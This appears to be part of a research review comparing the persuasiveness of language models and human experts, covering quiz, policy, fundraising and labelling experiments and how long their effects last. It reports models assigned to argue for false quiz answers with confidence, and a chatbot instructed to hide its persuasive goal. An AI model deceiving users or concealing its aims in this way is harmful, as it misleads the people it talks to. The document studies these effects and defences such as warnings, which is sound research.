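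The decline seems to depend more on what the models wrote than on whether quiz takers thought their partner was an AI. With either model, about nine in ten realized they were talking to an AI, which might also have reduced their trust. But in the human chats, about half of the quiz takers wrongly thought their partner was an AI, and they complied about as often as those who thought their partner was human. Neither group became harder to deceive over time. Liu and colleagues warn, however, that the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

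Overall, the evidence favors learned distrust over repetitive phrasing, mainly because the decline was concentrated in deceptive questions. Both could have contributed.

### When a confident advisor turns out to be wrong

Research on human advisors offers a reason why a model might lose more credibility than a person when caught in a mistake. Sah and MacCoun (2011), in *Unconvinced but Persuaded*, describe two competing hypotheses. The first, the confidence heuristic, is that more confidence is always better. The second, the calibration hypothesis, is that confidence backfires once the speaker makes a mistake, even a peripheral one.

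Experiments in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) suggest that the effect of confidence depends on whether people learn how accurate an advisor is. Accurate advisors benefited from showing confidence, but confident advisors who proved inaccurate were rated low in credibility. When feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, people went back to relying on confidence. They were also less likely to check confident advice.

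The quiz had elements of both situations. Quiz takers did not learn the correct answers until the end, so they could tell a persuader was wrong only if they already knew enough about the question. Someone who knew that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* would have noticed the error when Claude confidently named the *Endeavour*. On a question about Vanuatu, the same person might have had only Claude's manner to go on, along with a poor opinion of it from the earlier question.

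If the calibration hypothesis explains the difference between models and people, human persuaders kept their influence because they had sounded less certain when they were wrong. A confident tone would then help persuaders early in the quiz and hurt them later. But the human persuaders also had less influence to lose, and some lied very confidently. A more direct test would check whether compliance fell most after the most emphatic false claims, whether a model or a person made them. Liu and colleagues did not report this analysis.

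People taking the quiz could also learn unusually fast that the models were misleading them, since the models argued for the wrong answer about half the time. People would have far fewer chances to catch a chatbot that is usually right and misleads them on only one subject, so its influence might last much longer.

Persuasion can also fade with time, even if nobody catches the persuader in a lie. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the people whom models or humans had tried to persuade in policy conversations five to ten months earlier. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attitudes that people change without much thought tend to fade sooner, so the models' effect should have faded faster if they had relied more than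 the human persuaders on superficial cues such as tone. Instead, about 14% of the models' effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders', though these estimates are too uncertain to show that the models' effect lasts longer.

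## How far can the comparisons be trusted?

The expert-persuader experiments are large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the models' lead. Two worries are more serious: that the conditions favored the models, and that a lead measured minutes after a text chat would shrink in other settings. Some of these objections have good answers, but others would take new experiments to settle.

### Were the human persuaders good enough?

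Debaters and canvassers are much stronger opponents than crowd workers, but unlike political consultants, neither group normally writes political messages for a living. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against eight consultants with experience in political messaging strategy.

The consultants wrote messages of under 200 words for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length. One version only argued for the position, and another also adopted the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican, without naming a party. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between the two parties, rated their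 support for the statements. Most participants first read one message on each statement.

The table shows how much more persuasive GPT-4's messages were than the consultants'. A negative figure means the consultants' messages were more persuasive. The last column includes only readers whose party matched GPT-4's role.

| Position argued | GPT-4 without a role (pp) | GPT-4 as a member of the reader's party (pp) |
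| --- | --- | --- |
| Elections are rigged | +4.1 | +6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections are not rigged | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are a bad solution | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | +1.5 | +1.2 |

GPT-4 led the consultants by about five points on the three positions associated with the American right and tied with them on the three associated with the left. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. They may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe, though they don't seem to have put in less effort, since their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones.

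Even the tie between GPT-4 and the consultants may underrate the consultants. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that consultants often work in groups, may spend weeks on a message, and may be more used to writing slogans or speeches than a paragraph of 8 to 12 sentences. The consultants' result also rests on only three messages for each position, so one weak message could change it a lot. On the other hand, the comparison may also underrate language models, because GPT-4 is now an old model and had no chance to reply to anyone.

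The objection about belief applies less to the debaters in the expert-persuader experiments. They chose the positions themselves, and competitive debaters regularly have to argue for a side they don't hold. But Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than anyone they tested.

### What do meta-analyses find on average?

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the studies use different scales, the analysts first convert each result into a standardized difference, such as Hedges' *g*:

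*g* = (average with a model − average with people) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The effect size *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. In the quiz experiment, for example, Liu and colleagues found a 7.6-point lead for Claude, and compliance rates had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so *g* is about 0.38.

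*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 (range −0.05 to 0.09), so models and people were about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from a much broader set of 121 experiments, with communicators such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. It predates current models, so it is poor evidence about them.

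These averages mostly describe different situations from the expert-persuader experiments, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and the studies they found used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 estimates come from single messages rather than conversations. Two are based on people's ratings of how effective a message seemed.

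The results also varied a great deal from study to study. Hölbling and colleagues report an *I*² of 76%, meaning that about three quarters of the variation comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that the true difference between models and people is between −0.2 and 0.2 in most settings, with an average near zero. Models would then be modestly more or less persuasive than people, depending on the setting.

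It is much less clear what determines whether models or people persuade better. Tested separately, the type of model, the subject and the format (a message or a conversation) made no detectable difference. Analysed together, they appeared to explain 82% of the variation, with models doing better in conversations. But the combined analysis estimates five effects from 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may overfit, meaning it may describe chance patterns in these studies. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 do better against people than GPT-4 does, which is hard to believe.

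A newer estimate is slightly more favorable to models. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used a system of AI agents to find the studies, extract the numbers and run the analysis. The agents pooled 20 estimates from eight studies and found an average difference of 0.14 (range 0.06 to 0.23), with an *I*² of 88%.

This is not good evidence that models have improved. The question given to the agents allowed comparisons with any message that a language model hadn't written, not only messages by people. One of the eight studies measured which messages people preferred, and Taherinezhad and colleagues count its inclusion as an error. Only one study was new enough to fall outside the earlier search. The results vary so much that the average depends heavily on which studies are included, and it is a poor guide to any particular comparison.

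### Did the models have better instructions?

In the policy conversations, the models' prompt gave them a strategy already known to work, while the people chose their own. Part of the models' lead may therefore come from better instructions.

The 2025 experiments give a rough idea of how much of the models' lead could come from better instructions. Among large commercial models, the information prompt was 2.8 points more persuasive than a prompt that only told the model to persuade. Subtracting this from the models' lead over the debaters leaves 1.8 of 4.6 points, and subtracting it from their lead over random laypeople leaves 5.4 of 8.2. Better instructions could therefore account for more than half of the lead over the debaters, but this assumes that the prompt matters as much for newer models, which may use more facts without being told to.

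One reply is that the debaters also had help, since they had paid research time and chose the issues. They also read the models' prompt during coaching and became hardly any more persuasive, although they may have typed too slowly to follow it. Another reply is that anyone who uses a model for persuasion can copy a good prompt, so the advantage is real in practice. That supports the claim that models with good prompts out-persuade skilled people, but it doesn't show whether models and people differ in which strategies work for them.

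A fair test of strategy would randomly assign both models and skilled people to the same strategies, for example facts and stories. The main result would then be the difference between two differences:

(models with facts − models with stories) − (people with facts − people with stories)

If this came to zero, facts would help both kinds of persuader equally. A positive result would mean that they help models more. Several other conditions would have to hold for the result to mean much:

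- Another group of models and people should choose freely, because forcing a gifted storyteller to list statistics could make people look worse than they are.
- Both sides should get the same advice and practice, with feedback on how far each partner's opinion moved.
- Some conversations should limit the length and speed of the model's messages, so that a difference in strategy isn't also a difference in the amount of text.
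- The researchers should check the transcripts to see who followed the instructions, even though strategy labels are imperfect.

The results of a comparison can also depend on which outcome is measured. In the petition studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. A test that measured only attitudes would therefore favor whichever side was better at supplying facts.

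Such a test would need to be large. Judging by the precision of the expert-persuader experiments, 1,000 conversations in each of the four groups would leave the result uncertain by about 2.3 points either way. The best and worst strategies for models were less than four points apart in 2025, so a test of that size could easily miss a real difference between models and people.

### Would people do better by voice or in person?

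The comparisons with skilled people all took place in writing and between strangers. This is realistic for some purposes, such as political campaigns, which send billions of text messages each election cycle and sometimes let volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters. But Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their chat interface may have slowed people down, because nobody could paste in prepared text. A campaign could give its volunteers a page of facts for every common objection, ready to paste. The researchers could have allowed prepared text and still kept out AI-written text by collecting each person's answers in advance and building them into the chat window.

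Speech might change the comparison even more. The debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, or 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People usually speak at around 150 words a minute. A model would have to slow to roughly that speed, since listeners couldn't follow 294 words in a second. If the models' lead comes from producing more text in less time, it should shrink in a spoken conversation, even if people gain nothing from tone of voice or rapport.

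Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rapport, empathy and a persuader's standing may matter more in face-to-face settings such as courtrooms and negotiations. The research they cite gives some reason to doubt that people would become much more persuasive there. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and skilled listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But those results don't show what happens when a model and a person both speak aloud, or when a person is in the room.

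The relationship between persuader and listener could matter more than the medium. Much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, as when a friend sends a reminder to vote or a doctor writes to a patient. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found such messages unusually effective because of the relationship. A model that persuades people better than a stranger does may not persuade them better than someone they already trust.

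### Did the choice of persuadees distort the results?

The persuadees were online participants who had agreed to a paid conversation of about 14 minutes, and many came back for several sessions. Most voters wouldn't give a campaign that much attention. The models' lead also appeared in people's first sessions, and it was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. This makes it unlikely that one unusual kind of participant produced the result. But everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part, so people who would refuse might still respond differently.

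Dropouts are another possible source of error. About 4% to 5% of matched persuadees in the policy studies left without giving a final rating. In Studies 1 and 2, fewer people left after talking to a model than after talking to a person, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed.

Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds to check how much uneven dropout could matter. This method removes the most persuaded members of the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have the same response rate, then compares the groups. It then repeats the comparison with the least persuaded members removed instead. The true difference should lie between the two results. The models were ahead even in the result least favorable to them, so dropouts can't explain their lead.

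### Does it matter who people think they are talking to?

In the quiz experiment, 91% of people paired with Claude identified their partner as an AI, while only 49% of those paired with a human identified their partner as a person. This could have inflated Claude's lead if people trust AI more than strangers on factual questions, or reduced it if they distrust AI. In the expert-persuader experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask persuadees what they thought their partner was, because most still had conversations ahead that the question could have affected.

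Researchers can test whether a message's supposed author affects how persuasive it is by changing what people believe about the author while keeping the text the same. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Nearly everyone in the first two groups believed the label.

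The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. They were 1.0 point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that chance could easily explain (range from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more). Messages with the AI label and messages with no label were almost equally persuasive. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who doubted the label, the messages were 1.8 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label (range from 3.7 points less to 0.1 more). The AI label may therefore make messages slightly less persuasive, but leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

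Earlier studies found that people prefer news or health messages written by humans, but this preference evidently doesn't have to affect persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labeling a message as AI-written may have especially little effect when the message is logical and factual, because readers can find the argument credible whoever wrote it. They expect that the label might reduce persuasion more when a model tells personal stories.

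Labels make little difference in live conversation either. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults chatted with the same persuasive model in July 2026. Their support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. But between 98% and 99% of people in every group thought they had talked to a chatbot, so almost nobody learned anything new from the label. A 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which the same paper cites, is a better test of whether that belief matters. It found that persuasion was similar whether people thought their partner was an AI or a person.

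In the study with political consultants, 25% of those who had read only human messages named an AI as the likely author, compared with 22% of those who had read GPT-4's. Because these shares were so similar, beliefs about the author are unlikely to explain GPT-4's lead over the consultants. In the quiz, people paired with Claude were much more likely than those paired with a person to think their partner was an AI. But quiz takers who mistook a human partner for an AI complied about as often as those who didn't, which suggests that the belief itself made little difference.

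Learning a persuader's purpose weakens its effect more than learning that it is an AI. A third group in the British experiment saw the AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including an instruction to hide its goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short general warning that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Some were also told which side the model would argue, but this made no detectable difference. The warnings cut attitude change by an estimated 48% (range 37% to 59%).

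That percentage depends on how they combined the results. Without a warning, the average change was 8.4 points, and a warning reduced it by 2.1 points, which is closer to a quarter. The 8.4 figure is very uncertain, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Still, both studies suggest that the models' effects would be smaller if people knew what the models were meant to do.

Neither study included human persuaders. A notice that a canvasser is paid to persuade might reduce the canvasser's effect as much as a notice reduces the model's, in which case the model would still be more persuasive.

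### What is left after five to ten months?

Most of these results come from ratings that people gave minutes after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants who had been targets of persuasion on policy again in September 2026, most of the effect had faded, whether the persuader was a model or a person. The models' lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (range 0.5 to 2.4).

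The small part of the effect that lasted five to ten months was probably a real change of opinion. Participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear, which would look like persuasion in the first survey, but they would have little reason to repeat the same answer months later. We can't tell from this how much of the part that disappeared was also a real change of opinion.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, meaning they didn't publicly record their plan for it before collecting the data. Readers therefore can't tell whether the researchers chose the analysis, or decided to report the follow-up at all, after seeing the results. This risk seems fairly low, because they reused the attitude questions and preregistered statistical models from the main experiments. Participants were also still in their randomly assigned groups, so news events in the intervening months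 should have affected all the groups alike.

The choice of analysis matters more for some claims than for others. The models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and no reasonable analysis would turn that into a lasting effect of ten points. The claim that the effect was still above zero is less certain, because its range runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points and a slightly different analysis might include zero. A preregistered repeat would be most useful for testing that claim.

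About 69% of the original persuadees in the policy studies answered the follow-up. Those who had talked to a model were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person. The models also remained more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for who had dropped out.

The results on donations are less clear. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, persuadees received a new £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. Claude's partners gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' partners, with a range from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more. If a quarter of Claude's original 14.7-pence lead had remained, as it did for attitudes, the difference would be about 3.7 pence, which is within that range. We therefore can't conclude from the follow-up that the effect on giving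 faded faster than the effect on opinions.

A fading effect also matters less for donations, because the charity keeps the money from the first conversation. A political campaign that changes someone's mind in spring needs the change to last until the vote in November. The campaign could talk to them again before then, but the follow-up can't show whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.
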